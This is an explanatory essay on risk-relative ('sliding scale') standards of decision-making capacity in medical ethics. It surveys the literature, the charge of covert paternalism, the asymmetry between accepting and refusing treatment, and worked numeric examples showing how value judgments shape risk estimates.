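# Value-laden risk judgments and covert paternalism in stakes-based consent standards

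## What is a stakes-based consent standard?

A stakes-based consent standard requires a person to have more decision-making ability for a riskier decision to count as their own. Medical ethicists, who developed the idea, usually call it a sliding scale, or a risk-relative or risk-sensitive standard. In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) compare a patient choosing between two similarly effective antibiotics with one deciding whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. An assessor who uses a sliding scale may require much more ability from the second patient. Clinicians use the rule widely, but ethicists have argued about it since the 1980s. Of the 41 publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 favoured raising the required level of ability itself as risk increases.

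The idea has a recent counterpart in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools, for example to edit files or send messages. Agents also face stricter checks for riskier actions. One such check is a permission prompt, a request for the user's approval that appears before the agent acts.

### Informed consent and the gate in front of it

Informed consent is a patient's own authorisation of a treatment, given freely and with an adequate understanding of what the treatment involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, it arose in the second half of the twentieth century as a response to widespread paternalism among physicians and clinical researchers. Many health professionals use a four-part checklist: the patient has the capacity to decide, the doctor discloses the relevant facts, the patient understands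 them, and the patient accepts or refuses voluntarily. Disclosure is on the list mainly because doctors usually know much more than patients. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) point out in *A Theory of Informed Consent* that a physician undergoing a procedure could give well-informed consent without any disclosure.

Capacity, called "competence" in older texts, means the abilities a person needs for a particular decision to be theirs to make. A patient with capacity has decisional authority, so doctors must act on the decision even if they think it foolish. Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, credits Faden and Beauchamp with the now common image of capacity as a gatekeeper. She describes the patient's authority as essentially a veto. The patient can refuse any treatment and can choose among the options that doctors consider appropriate, but cannot demand whatever treatment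 they like.

A patient who lacks capacity can no longer veto treatment. Someone else, usually a relative, makes the final decision and can agree to treatment that the patient is still refusing. The patient's wishes should still carry some weight, and treatment may fail if the patient will not cooperate.

Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, distinguishes the kinds of interference from which decisional authority protects people: checks on their competence, delays during those checks, and a permanent block on what they want to do. He imagines Maude, a woman who has long wanted a surgeon to amputate her leg. The surgeon may delay and question her at first. But once Maude has shown that she is competent to make this choice, Roberts thinks further delay and questioning would itself be a serious interference with her life, because people care about when their plans come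 about as well as whether they do.

Most patients never have their capacity assessed. In many Western jurisdictions, the law presumes that adults have capacity, and doctors assess it only when something gives them reason to doubt it. Schöne-Seifert notes that the most prominent reason is that the patient has refused the doctor's recommendation. A finding of incapacity applies only to the decision at hand, since a person may be able to make one medical decision but not another.

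In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, Appelbaum and Grisso (1988) found four abilities in the legal standards, and their list remains the most common model of what assessors look for. The first is communicating a choice, which a stroke can prevent even in someone whose mind is intact. The second is understanding the relevant facts about the illness and the treatment. The third is appreciation, which means believing that those facts apply to oneself, and a patient may lack it even if he can recite them correctly. The fourth is reasoning, which means working through the options to a conclusion that fits one's starting points.

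A poor conclusion does not prove poor reasoning in this sense. In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, Culver and Gert (1990) describe a severely depressed man who wants to die, refuses food and fluids, and knows exactly what will happen. They argue that he has all four abilities because his refusal is logically consistent with his wish to die.

These abilities come in degrees, but a patient is judged either competent or not. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, complains that much writing on the subject fails to distinguish the degree of ability from the verdict. How well a patient understands her situation is a question of fact, but whether she understands it well enough for her decision to stand, right or wrong, is a normative judgment. In practice, the physician often makes that judgment. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual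 disability*, an examination of nine Dutch cases, includes one patient who was judged competent although the physician had stated that she did not have all four abilities.

### Drane's three levels and Buchanan and Brock's comparison

Unlike a fixed standard, a sliding scale varies the cut-off from one decision to another. Schöne-Seifert finds forerunners of the sliding scale in a 1977 article by Roth, Meisel and Lidz and in the 1982 work of a US President's Commission. The debate itself seems to have begun with a 1984 article by the ethicist James Drane. His 1985 paper contains the best-known version, a three-level model that Culver and Gert reproduce in order to criticize it.

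Drane's first level covers treatments that are safe and effective and have few alternatives. The patient need only be aware of the situation and agree. The second level covers cases where the diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or may not work, or there are other options, including no treatment. The patient must understand the risks and outcomes of the options and be able to decide on that basis. The third level covers decisions that Drane calls dangerous, which threaten the patient's life and go against both professional and public ideas of what is rational. The patient must give reasons that show he has thought through the medical issues and connected them to his own values. The reasons need not be scientific or widely accepted, but they cannot be purely private or idiosyncratic.

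Refusing life-sustaining treatment will often fall under Drane's third level. The choice between two antibiotics is harder to place, because Drane's levels depend on uncertainty and the number of options as well as danger. The stakes are very low, but there are alternative treatments, so read literally, the choice belongs to the second level.

In *Deciding for Others* (1986), and again in their 1989 book of the same title, Buchanan and Brock defended a version in which the assessor makes a single comparison, between the expected balance of harms and benefits of the patient's choice and that of the alternatives. The patient needs only a minimal level of capacity if their choice is substantially better, but the highest level if it is substantially worse.

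This comparison measures the risk of the choice, meaning how much worse the chosen option looks than the best alternative. This differs from the stakes of the decision, which are how much depends on it whichever option the person picks. In Buchanan and Brock's example, an otherwise healthy person needs a low-risk procedure that will save her life. The stakes are as high as they could be whatever she decides, but the risk of her choice is slight if she consents and enormous if she refuses. Buchanan and Brock therefore require minimal capacity if she consents and the highest if she refuses, and they openly accept that a patient may be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. Berens and Kim define risk as the seriousness or momentousness of a decision, which is closer to the stakes. English judges have also spoken of the gravity of the decision. Which measure one uses hardly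 matters for the antibiotics, but it matters a great deal for life-sustaining treatment.

Neither measure settles which abilities a person needs at the top of the scale but not at the bottom. Parker, quoted by Berens and Kim, objected in 2004 that most of these accounts state only that higher risk calls for a higher standard. Drane was more specific, requiring a person at the top of the scale to be able to give reasons.

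### Why let the bar move?

Assessors can make two kinds of mistake. They may judge a capable person incapable and overrule a decision that was hers to make, or judge an incapable person capable and let him come to harm through a choice he did not understand. Drane identified both errors in 1984, and they are the basis of the main argument for the sliding scale. When abilities are hard to judge, no threshold for capacity eliminates both errors. A higher threshold stops more incapable people from harming themselves but also overrules more capable people, and a lower one does the reverse. The right threshold therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

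Suppose a confused patient picks one of the two antibiotics. Wrongly letting the choice stand does almost no harm, because the drugs are about equally good, while wrongly overruling it subjects him to an indignity that benefits nobody. If the same patient, equally confused, refuses the treatment that is keeping him alive without understanding what he is doing, he will die if the refusal is respected. Wrongly trusting him is more harmful here because the risk is greater. According to the argument, the assessor should therefore accept a greater chance of wrongly overruling him to avoid that harm, which means applying a higher standard.

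This argument is persuasive up to a point, but the wrong of overruling a capable person also grows with the stakes. Someone who clearly understands her situation and is forced onto life support after refusing it is wronged far more than someone given a different antibiotic from the one she chose. The standard for capacity should rise with the stakes only if the harm from a mistaken choice grows faster than the wrong of a mistaken override. It probably often does, because death is final, but this claim needs an argument and seldom gets one. Berens and Kim counted 14 publications that praise the sliding scale for balancing autonomy against welfare and seven that appeal to the balance of errors, and found that, with a few exceptions, they do not explain the balancing in detail. The same reasoning might also support requiring stronger evidence of the same ability rather than more ability.

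Defenders also argue against using a single standard for every decision. If it were high enough for the refusal of life support, people with mild impairments would lose small choices they could safely make for themselves. Assessors would also spend a lot of time on trivial decisions, a problem Winick stressed in 1991. If the standard were low enough for the antibiotics, people who barely understood what was happening to them could refuse life-saving treatment.

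A supporter of the fixed standard can answer that an intermediate threshold would be adequate. Den Hartogh objects that the supporter must then say where to set it and why. If only people's control over their own lives matters, being able to tell the options apart and choose one should be enough. Hardly anyone accepts so low a standard, and in his view any stricter one already gives weight to another value, such as the person's welfare.

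This is a real difficulty for the fixed standard, but it does not quite show that the bar should move from case to case, since one could weigh welfare once, when setting the bar, and then leave it there. Den Hartogh thinks this is inadequate because autonomy and welfare are not at stake to the same extent in every decision. He grants that people are bad at establishing what is really in someone else's interests, and he calls this the strongest argument for keeping such considerations out, at least in law. Schöne-Seifert, who favours a fixed standard, also worries that if the bar drops far enough for trivial decisions, people with severe mental disturbances will count as deciding autonomously when they are not.

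### Paternalism and the height of the bar

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* offers three conditions for paternalism: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes this will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. A doctor withholding a grim diagnosis to spare the patient distress would be an ordinary example.

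Most people's view of the interference depends on capacity, although it is not one of the three conditions. In John Stuart Mill's standard illustration, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and no one can warn him in a language he speaks. Almost everyone would allow a bystander to grab him. If he turns out to know about the damage and means to cross anyway, a soft paternalist says that the bystander must let go, while a hard paternalist says that it may sometimes be right to hold on. Den Hartogh applies the terms to capacity, calling paternalism soft when the person lacks it and hard when the person has it. The orthodox view is that soft paternalism is sometimes justified and hard paternalism never is. On that view, a doctor who overrides a patient for her own good is protecting her if she lacks capacity but wronging her if she has it.

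The bridge example makes soft paternalism look more innocent than it often is, because the man on the bridge will be grateful once someone explains. A woman with dementia will not be grateful to carers who won't let her cook her own meals or spend her own money. Den Hartogh remarks that one can justify the interference in such cases, but cannot justify it to her.

Whether doctors may override a patient's refusal therefore depends heavily on where the capacity standard sets the threshold. For example, a forgetful woman who follows most of what her doctors tell her might refuse an operation that would probably save her life. If her abilities rate six out of ten and the threshold is five, she has capacity, and operating against her will is hard paternalism, which the orthodox view forbids. If her doctors judge the refusal very dangerous and raise the threshold to seven, she lacks capacity, and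 operating against her will becomes soft paternalism, which they may be able to defend, even though her understanding, reasons and wishes haven't changed.

A fixed standard doesn't avoid this entirely, since somebody had to choose the five, but they chose it without knowing about her or her operation. On Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale, the height of the bar depends on an estimate of how bad her choice is for her, and a doctor who wanted to override a capable patient would point to the same estimate. There is also no agreed rate at which a worse estimate should raise the bar. Buchanan and Brock wrote that there is no uniquely correct answer to how much weight well-being should have against self-determination, and that people weigh the two quite differently.

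## How can a risk rating make capacity depend on agreement?

On Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale, a doctor's opinion of a patient's choice helps to decide whether the patient was fit to make it. Critics have objected to this in several ways, and their objections fit together into one argument:

1. On a sliding scale, the ability a person needs rises with the risk of their choice.
2. An assessor estimates that risk by ranking the options according to how good or bad they would be for the person.
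3. The ranking rests partly on the assessor's values, which the person may not share.
4. A person who picks the option that the assessor ranks highest therefore needs less ability than a person who picks a lower one.
5. Some people have enough ability to meet the lower requirement but not the higher one. Whether they have capacity depends on whether they agree with the assessor's ranking.
6. A person without capacity loses decisional authority, and others may then choose for that person's own good.

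Some people lose the right to decide because they disagree with the assessor about what is good for them, although the official reason is that they lack the ability to decide.

Premise 1 describes the sliding scale when "risk" means the risk of the choice, and premise 6 describes the gatekeeping role of capacity. Defenders of the scale have the most room to dispute premise 3, because an estimate of risk combines medical facts, such as the chance of dying in surgery, with views about which outcomes are worse. If the facts alone determined the ranking, a patient who disagreed with it would be making a factual mistake.

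An assessor who applies the scale exactly as Buchanan and Brock intended, and who sincerely believes he is judging ability, will still find some patients incapable because they ranked the options differently from him. Schöne-Seifert calls this hidden paternalism. Someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the doctor overrode the patient because she lacked ability or to stop her from harming herself.

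### Values, results and abuse

Critics often make several complaints here without distinguishing them. Berens and Kim found eight complaints about the assessor's values, the earliest in Saks's *Competency to Refuse Treatment* (1991). Saks wrote in a 1999 article that the evaluator can declare a choice problematic "based upon his or her own values".

The philosopher Mark Wicclair argued in 1991 that an assessment of capacity should examine how a person reaches a decision, not what the decision is, whereas a sliding scale lets the result count. He also warned that people who think great risks justify paternalism may abuse the scale by setting the standards "arbitrarily and unattainably high". Parker also called the sliding scale paternalistic in 2004. Schöne-Seifert adds that its defenders do not say exactly what would make someone competent to make a hazardous decision, so an assessor could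 hold that nobody is ever competent to make certain choices, such as suicide.

A hospital could fix one of these faults without fixing the others. If it measured risk by a patient's own written statement of what she cares about, the assessor's values would matter less, but the patient would still need more ability to choose against her statement than to choose in line with it, so Wicclair's complaint about results would stand. If the hospital instead set one high requirement for any decision about heart surgery, the requirement would be the same whether a patient accepted or refused, but it would still depend on somebody's view of how serious heart surgery is. A dishonest assessor can abuse even a fixed standard by putting harder questions to the patients he wants to overrule. Second opinions and published thresholds might reduce abuse, but they would do little about the other two complaints,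 which also apply to a scrupulous assessor.

Saks's worry is that an assessor at the bedside judges a patient's choice by his own values. Someone can share this worry without demanding that capacity assessments be free of value judgments. Four publications in Berens and Kim's review make that demand, and ten reply that it is impossible to meet. The ten are right, because someone must decide how much ability is enough even under a fixed standard. Schöne-Seifert accepts this, although she opposes the sliding scale. But a committee's reliance on values in writing the general standard does not address Saks's worry about the assessor judging a particular patient's choice.

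### How common is each argument?

Berens and Kim searched three databases, up to February 2022, for peer-reviewed publications in English that argue for or against the sliding scale. The search returned 1,058 articles, of which 28 qualified. They added 13 publications that the search had missed, for a total of 36 articles and five books. They then listed the arguments and recorded which publications used each one.

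They distinguish two forms of the sliding scale. In the ability version, higher risk requires more ability, and in the evidence version it requires more evidence of the same ability. Twenty-two publications favour the ability version, 12 favour only the evidence version, and seven favour neither. No critic in the review attacked the evidence version, so the criticisms below all concern the ability version.

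| Charge | Publications | Matching reply | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person could be able to accept a treatment but not to refuse it | 11 | This is acceptable, or the scale can do without it | 15 |
| It is paternalistic or open to paternalistic abuse | 11 | It is not paternalistic | 13 |
| It judges by outcome | 9 | Outcome alone does not decide | 10 |
| It imports the assessor's values | 8 | It fits the standard of a reasonable person | 10 |
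| It brings values into a neutral assessment | 4 | No assessment of capacity is neutral | 10 |

These counts measure how popular an argument is, which is no guide to how good it is. They also do not divide the authors neatly into two camps. Saks's 1999 article, which contains the complaint about the evaluator's values, is one of the 22 publications that favour the ability version. The figure for paternalism combines authors who think the sliding scale is inherently paternalistic with authors who think it merely invites abuse, so it does not show how many hold each view.

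The appeal to a reasonable person is the most direct answer to Saks. Buchanan and Brock argued in 1986 that doctors' recommendations are usually in their patients' interests, so it is reasonable to presume, until there is evidence otherwise, that a refusal is not. This presumption does not depend on any one doctor's tastes, and it gives doctors a good reason to ask more questions when a patient refuses, but a weaker reason to demand more ability from her. The presumption is least reliable for patients with unusual values, such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, and these patients are also the most likely to disagree with the assessor's ranking.

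Berens and Kim also found that authors' views of well-being were associated with their views of the sliding scale. Of the 15 publications that mainly use an objective or shared idea of what is good for a person, 12 support the ability version, compared with two of the six that mainly use the person's own idea. The numbers are small and the coding took some judgment, but the pattern makes sense, because writers who think other people can tell what is good for a patient have less reason to worry about an assessor's ranking.

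Some of the disagreement is about how to define capacity. None of the nine publications that define it only by a person's internal abilities supports the ability version, while 16 of the 17 that also count outside circumstances do. The objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition, because a hospital would still have to decide whose refusals to honour.

### A worked example

A small model shows how much agreement matters and to whom. Let *a* be a patient's ability, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, and let *r* be the risk of the choice, also from 0 to 1, as the assessor ranks the options. Suppose that the patient has capacity if

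*a* ≥ 0.4 + 0.5*r*

The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure ability this precisely, but the rule has the shape that Buchanan and Brock describe.

Suppose an assessor thinks that an operation is clearly a patient's best option. If the patient accepts it, she has chosen what he thinks is best, so *r* is 0 and she needs an ability of 0.4. He rates the risk of refusing at 0.6, so to refuse she needs 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is 0.7. A patient with an ability of 0.8 may accept or refuse, and a patient with 0.3 may do neither. A patient with 0.55 may accept the operation but may not refuse it.

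Agreement therefore changes the verdict only for patients in the band from 0.4 up to 0.7. The band is 0.5*r* wide, so it grows as the assessor's opinion of the refusal gets worse. Even at the worst possible rating, the band ends at 0.9, so a patient above that can refuse anything.

A second assessor might agree about the patient's ability but think that life after the operation would be almost as hard as life without it. She rates the risk of refusing at 0.1, which makes the requirement 0.45, so she finds that the patient, at 0.55, can refuse. An assessor who considered the operation a mistake would reverse the original verdict. He would see no risk in refusing, and if he rated the risk of accepting at 0.6, the same patient would be allowed to refuse the operation but not to accept it.

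The 0.5 in the formula sets how much the requirement rises with risk, and choosing it is also a value judgment. If it were 0.2, even the assessor who rates the risk of refusing at 0.6 would require only 0.52, and the patient at 0.55 could refuse.

In hospitals, verdicts about capacity sometimes change along with the risk rating. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists who see patients in general hospitals, includes a woman with anorexia nervosa and difficulty swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Two different people assessed her, so the lower risk may not fully explain the change. The risk rating also changed because a factual mistake was corrected, which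 is a good reason to change it. The objection is about ratings that differ because the assessors have different values.

In *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, Kim and Berens (2023) give a full defence of the sliding scale as coherent and free of paternalism. They use a similar picture, a scale of ability from 0 (a coma) to 100 (perfect). People at the two ends are obviously incompetent or obviously competent, and between them is a zone of uncertainty. A moving threshold can affect only the people in that zone.

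Kim and Berens point out that low-risk decisions are much more common than high-risk ones. A fixed threshold in the middle of the zone is too strict for low-risk decisions, so across all decisions it wrongly finds a larger number of competent people incompetent than a sliding scale does. This is a good reply to the claim that a fixed standard always protects freedom better. But they also show that for high-risk decisions, the sliding scale makes more of these errors. The total counts losing the choice between two antibiotics the same as losing the right to refuse surgery, so a lower total does little for a person who wrongly loses that right.

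Their picture also differs from the model above in that nobody knows for certain whether the people in their zone are competent. In the model, the assessors all know that the patient's ability is exactly 0.55 and still reach opposite verdicts. Better tests of ability would shrink a zone of uncertainty, but they would not remove the band in which agreement decides the verdict.

### Is it enough that outcome is never the sole test?

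Defenders often reply that a patient's choice is only one factor in the assessment. Drane wrote in 1985 that outcome was not the standard of competence in his model, only an important factor in one class of medical decisions. The worked example supports him. The patient at 0.8 is allowed to refuse even though the assessor disagrees with her, and the patient at 0.3 is not allowed to accept even though the assessor agrees. Neither Drane nor Buchanan and Brock simply equate capacity with agreement.

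The patient at 0.55 gains little from the fact that other factors also count. Suppose an employer hires men who score 60 on a test but requires women to score 70. He does not hire by sex alone, since many women pass and many men fail, but a woman who scored 65 has good reason to complain. Risk may be a better reason than sex for a higher requirement, but defenders need to argue for that, and pointing out that other factors count does not do so.

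Defenders can fairly say that the patient's limited ability also contributes to the verdict, since she could have refused with an ability of 0.7. The objection's conclusion should therefore be that her disagreement is decisive given her ability, but only partly explains why she loses her say.

### What changes if risk means the stakes?

Agreeing with the assessor no longer helps the patient if *r* stands for the stakes of the decision, which are the same whether she accepts or refuses. If an assessor rates the stakes of the operation at 0.6, she needs a capacity of 0.7 for either answer, so with a capacity of 0.55 she may neither accept nor refuse. But the requirement still depends on the assessor's values. An assessor who thinks little depends on the operation, and rates the stakes at 0.1, requires 0.45 and lets her decide either way.

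| Patient's ability | Risk of refusing rated 0.6 | Risk of refusing rated 0.1 | Stakes rated 0.6 | Stakes rated 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | May do neither | May do neither | May do neither | May do neither |
| 0.55 | May only accept | May do either | May do neither | May do either |
| 0.8 | May do either | May do either | May do either | May do either |

The objection that capacity depends on agreement is separate from the objection that it depends on the assessor's values, so a reply to one may not answer the other. Measuring the stakes answers Wicclair's complaint about results but not Saks's complaint about values. Ranking the options by the patient's own values might answer Saks, but the patient would still need more ability to give one answer than to give the other.

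Schöne-Seifert draws almost the same distinction, between a scale that depends on the choice and one that depends on the set of options, and remarks that earlier writers had not pursued it systematically. On the second kind of scale, a patient might be competent to take or refuse nose drops for a cold, yet not competent to decide either way about treatment for severe neurological damage. She rejects this kind of scale too, but for a separate reason. She thinks that understanding that the risks of dental treatment are small takes the same basic abilities as understanding that the risks of brain surgery are large, and that ordinary people have these abilities, provided that doctors explain themselves clearly. She may be too optimistic about how clearly doctors explain, but her argument would apply even if every assessor rated the stakes identically.

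Measuring the stakes also means that a patient at 0.55 who wants the operation lacks the capacity to consent to it, so somebody else has to decide for her although everyone wants the same thing. In practice her doctors might never find out, because they mostly assess patients who refuse. Agreement would then still matter, because it would affect who gets assessed. A patient who accepted would go straight to surgery, while an equally able patient who refused would be assessed and found to lack capacity.

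### Can someone be able to accept but not to refuse?

The most disputed feature of the sliding scale is that it can let a patient accept a treatment but not refuse it. Wicclair raised this problem against Brock in 1991. Culver and Gert (1990) and Neil Manson (2015) argued that a sensible decision either way requires understanding both what the treatment would do and what would happen without it, so it is odd that one answer should require more ability than the other. Lawlor's *Cake or Death?* (2016) quotes John Harris, who called the asymmetry "palpable nonsense".

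Brock replied that accepting and refusing involve different processes of reasoning, if only because they end in different choices. That is true, but his argument requires that refusing take more ability than accepting, and a difference in reasoning is no reason to think it does. Two students who give different answers to a sum have also reasoned differently, yet the sum tests the same ability in both. A depressed patient might reason well when she accepts treatment and badly when she refuses it, but then her assessor can point to the bad reasoning and doesn't need a higher standard.

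In 1997, Ian Wilks tried to show that the asymmetry is familiar from other activities. He argued that an unreliable acrobat may be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one, although his chance of getting across is the same. Since only the danger differs, Wilks concluded that competence must depend partly on danger.

Cale (1999), in *Continuing the Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, answered that Wilks had confused competence to perform a task with competence in performing it. Manson later objected that an acrobat may be foolhardy to go without a net and still be competent to make that decision. Schöne-Seifert argues that the fair comparison is with the acrobat's decision to leave the net off, which depends less on balance than on judging his own skill honestly and understanding what a fall could do to him. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and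 Risk*, explains that the example is still tempting because part of being a competent tightrope walker is getting across without serious injury. But on the usual view of autonomy, which looks at how people decide, making safe choices is not part of being a competent chooser.

Schöne-Seifert also considers an example that does involve a decision. Soon after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, a European politician turns down responsibility for nuclear energy because she knows that she lacks the expertise. She is surely competent to decline. Schöne-Seifert argues that her lack of expertise does not make her incompetent to decide to accept, because running nuclear policy is a different task from deciding whether to take the job. To decide, she has to compare taking the job with declining it, whichever she ends up doing.

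Lawlor thinks many of the critics attack a view their opponents don't hold. He distinguishes how competent a person is from how competent a standard requires them to be. He knows of nobody who makes the absurd claim that a patient is more competent while accepting a treatment than while refusing it. Wilks claims only that the same degree of competence can be enough for one answer and too little for the other, as 0.55 is in the worked example. Manson's point about comprehension does not count against that claim. Lawlor is right, and calling the rule "nonsense" is too strong, since anyone can state and apply it.

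To show that such a rule could also be reasonable, Lawlor borrows a sketch in which the comedian Eddie Izzard imagines a Church of England inquisition that offers people cake or death. This is one decision with two options, unlike the acrobat's two walks. It is also extremely easy, so it counts against critics who say riskier decisions seem to need more ability only because they tend to be more complex. Lawlor thinks we may reasonably demand more competence from a person who chooses death than from one who chooses cake.

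Lawlor's own development of the example makes it less convincing. He imagines that the man who answers "death" is a non-native speaker who has never learned the word. Lawlor concedes that this man would not have been competent to choose cake either, since he did not understand the question. Giving him cake would still have been fine, because his incompetence would have done no harm. If that is why we hand over the cake so readily, we do not have to suppose that choosing cake takes less competence than choosing death.

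Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker went further in *Risk-related standards of competence are a nonsense* (2022). Douglas summarizes their case in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (2022). They suspect that people who share Wilks's intuition about the acrobat are confusing competence with safety. They also argue that intuitions about examples are not enough, and that Lawlor needs to explain why risk should matter. The difficulty of a decision might affect how much ability it takes, but a decision's difficulty often doesn't match its risk, since people face hard choices between harmless options and easy choices between dangerous ones. The follow-up, *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

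Critics are right that a choice does not take more ability merely because it is dangerous. A defender can answer that the connection between danger and the ability required is moral, and appeal to the argument from the two kinds of mistake. That argument explains the asymmetry, but it also ties the requirement to a judgment of how bad the possible outcomes are, and Saks's complaint starts from that judgment. Douglas and Pugh prefer to let risk affect how assessors test for capacity without making capacity itself depend on it.

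Lawlor also sees a problem of honesty. If doctors have already established a patient's level of competence and know that they would overrule her refusal, they are only pretending to offer her a choice when they ask for her consent. The problem disappears if nobody has assessed her yet. In an example from Wilks, a nurse offers treatment to a 76-year-old man in hospital. If he accepts, the staff make no special effort to check his competence, but if he refuses, they are likely to investigate it at length. Lawlor thinks this arrangement would involve no deception if the staff told the man about it beforehand. Lawlor defends different standards for accepting and refusing, but concludes that the difference in checking matters more in practice.

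Defenders disagree about how to answer Wicclair. Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry as a consequence of their view, and Brock and Wilks also treat accepting and refusing as separate decisions. Den Hartogh supports a sliding scale but thinks it should not include the asymmetry. On this view, a refusal may give doctors a reason to investigate a patient's competence when an acceptance would not, but if they conclude that she is incompetent to refuse, she is also incompetent to accept. This resolves Wicclair's puzzle in the same way as measuring the stakes does, but someone other than the patient still judges how much is at stake.

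## Where do values enter an estimate of risk?

Premise 3 of the objection is that an assessor ranks the options partly by his own values. This is true only if an estimate of risk contains more than facts.

Where values enter an estimate of risk depends largely on what "risk" means. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists five technical uses of the word, including an unwanted event, its cause and its probability. The standard use in professional risk analysis multiplies the probability of an unwanted event by a measure of how bad it would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this use entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Analysts often measure how bad an event is by the number of people killed, but other measures of severity give other measures of risk. Buchanan and Brock's comparison of expected harms and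 benefits also requires a probability and a value for each outcome.

These definitions have barely affected how people use the word "risk" outside technical work, so a doctor who writes "high risk" in a patient's notes may not be thinking of any of them. But the professional definition is the easiest to analyze.

### The price of a leg

Suppose a woman has a badly infected leg. If surgeons amputate it, she has a 95% chance of living with one leg and a 5% chance of dying. If she refuses, she has a 40% chance of living with both legs and a 60% chance of dying. Everyone accepts these figures. To compare the options, her doctors also need a scale of value, so they set life with both legs at 1 and death at 0. Life with one leg falls somewhere between, at *v*:

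Amputation: 0.95 × *v*

Refusal: 0.40 × 1 = 0.40

An assessor who thinks life with one leg is nearly as good as life with two might set *v* at 0.9. Amputation then scores 0.855 and refusal 0.40, a difference of 0.455, or almost half the distance between death and life with both legs. If *v* is 0.4, amputation scores 0.38 and refusal still scores 0.40, so refusal is no longer the risky option. On Buchanan and Brock's scale, the patient would now need slightly more ability to accept the operation than to refuse it. The ranking reverses when *v* falls below about 0.42 (0.40 divided by 0.95), even though the probabilities stay the same.

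A value of 0.4 is extreme. A person who held it would be equally willing to accept certain life with one leg or a gamble with a 40% chance of life with both legs and a 60% chance of death. Few people would accept that gamble, and a doctor whose patient would should ask what she thinks life after the operation would be like. If she wrongly believes that she would never leave her bed, he can correct her, and her *v* may rise. But if she knows what to expect and still thinks her life would be less than half as good as with both legs, she has made no factual mistake.

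An assessor who compares only the chances of death, 5% against 60%, still makes a value judgment about the leg. The comparison looks purely factual, but it ranks the options exactly as setting *v* at 1 would, as if losing the leg were no loss at all.

The facts still matter, and how much they matter depends on *v*. At 0.9, the patient's chance of surviving without surgery would have to be more than double the doctors' figure for refusal to score higher than amputation. At 0.5, amputation scores 0.475, and a doctor who put the chance of surviving without surgery at 50% instead of 40% would reverse the ranking. Two people who disagree about a close case like this may not know whether they disagree about the patient's chance of survival or about how bad it is to lose a leg.

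### Which parts are factual?

The most obvious value judgment in the calculation is how good life with one leg would be, but each of the other parts also combines a question of fact with a question of value.

| Part of the estimate | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What could happen after each option? | Which of these things are harms? |
| Weights | What is daily life with one leg like? | How much worse is it than life with two? |
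| Period | How long might she live, and how well would she adapt? | How much do later years matter compared with the next one? |
| Alternatives | What else could surgeons do? | Which options belong in the comparison? |
| Probabilities | What happened to similar patients? | Which remote possibilities can we ignore? |

The time period an assessor considers can by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose that anyone who survives lives for ten years, and that life with one leg is worth 0.3 in the first year, while the patient is in pain and learning to walk again, and 0.8 in each later year. An assessor who looks only at the first year gives amputation 0.285, below refusal's 0.40. Over all ten years, the average value of life with one leg is 0.75, and amputation scores about 0.71. Facts about how quickly people adapt can't settle whether a frightened patient ought to care as much about her eighth year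 as about her first.

The list of alternatives matters because Buchanan and Brock compare the patient's choice with the other options. Suppose a distant hospital offers an operation that has an 80% chance of saving both the patient's life and leg, and a 20% chance of death. For an assessor who sets *v* at 0.8, amputation scores 0.76, which is the best score if the only alternative is refusal but slightly worse than the score for the distant hospital's operation. Whether that operation exists is a factual question, but if the patient's insurer will not pay for it, somebody has to decide whether it counts as an alternative.

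The list of outcomes usually includes only what happens to the patient's body. A patient may also care about whether she dies at home, or whether anyone operates on her against her will. Hansson argues that the morality of a risk never depends only on the probabilities and values of its outcomes, because it also matters whether people take the risk themselves or impose it on others. If this patient refuses surgery, she takes a 60% risk of dying. If her doctors amputate anyway, they impose a 5% risk of dying on her and almost certainly take her leg. The calculation compares the two percentages but leaves out who chose the risk.

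Probabilities are often the part of the estimate least affected by values, but they still require judgment. A figure of 40% comes from earlier patients, and someone had to judge which of them were similar enough to this one. Doctors also round probabilities, and may tell a patient that the leg "won't recover" when they mean that it very rarely does. Hansson illustrates the problem with a revolver that he has checked and found empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded, but if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would go back to talking about probabilities. How small a chance we can ignore depends on what we would lose if we were wrong, and so does how much proof of incapacity an assessor should require.

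A patient may also doubt the figures themselves. Hansson points out that experts sometimes make mistakes, and that for a layperson this possibility may be a large part of the danger. A woman who is told "95%" and privately believes the figure is lower may be too suspicious, but rationality doesn't require her to treat experts as infallible.

Even after every number is settled, multiplying and adding them is a further choice. The usual argument for it is that results come close to the average over many cases, but Hansson notes that this fails for a single decision or a very rare event. A surgical department that treats hundreds of infected legs can rely on its averages, but the patient makes this decision once, and she may be more cautious or more daring than averaging implies. The score reflects her attitude to risk if *v* comes from asking her which gambles she would accept, as in the exchange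 described above. An assessor who gets his 0.9 by asking amputees how satisfied they are with their lives learns something useful, but nothing about that attitude.

### Slovic on the power to define risk

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued more broadly in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that people who define risk differently are likely to rank the available actions differently, and concluded that "defining risk is thus an exercise in power".

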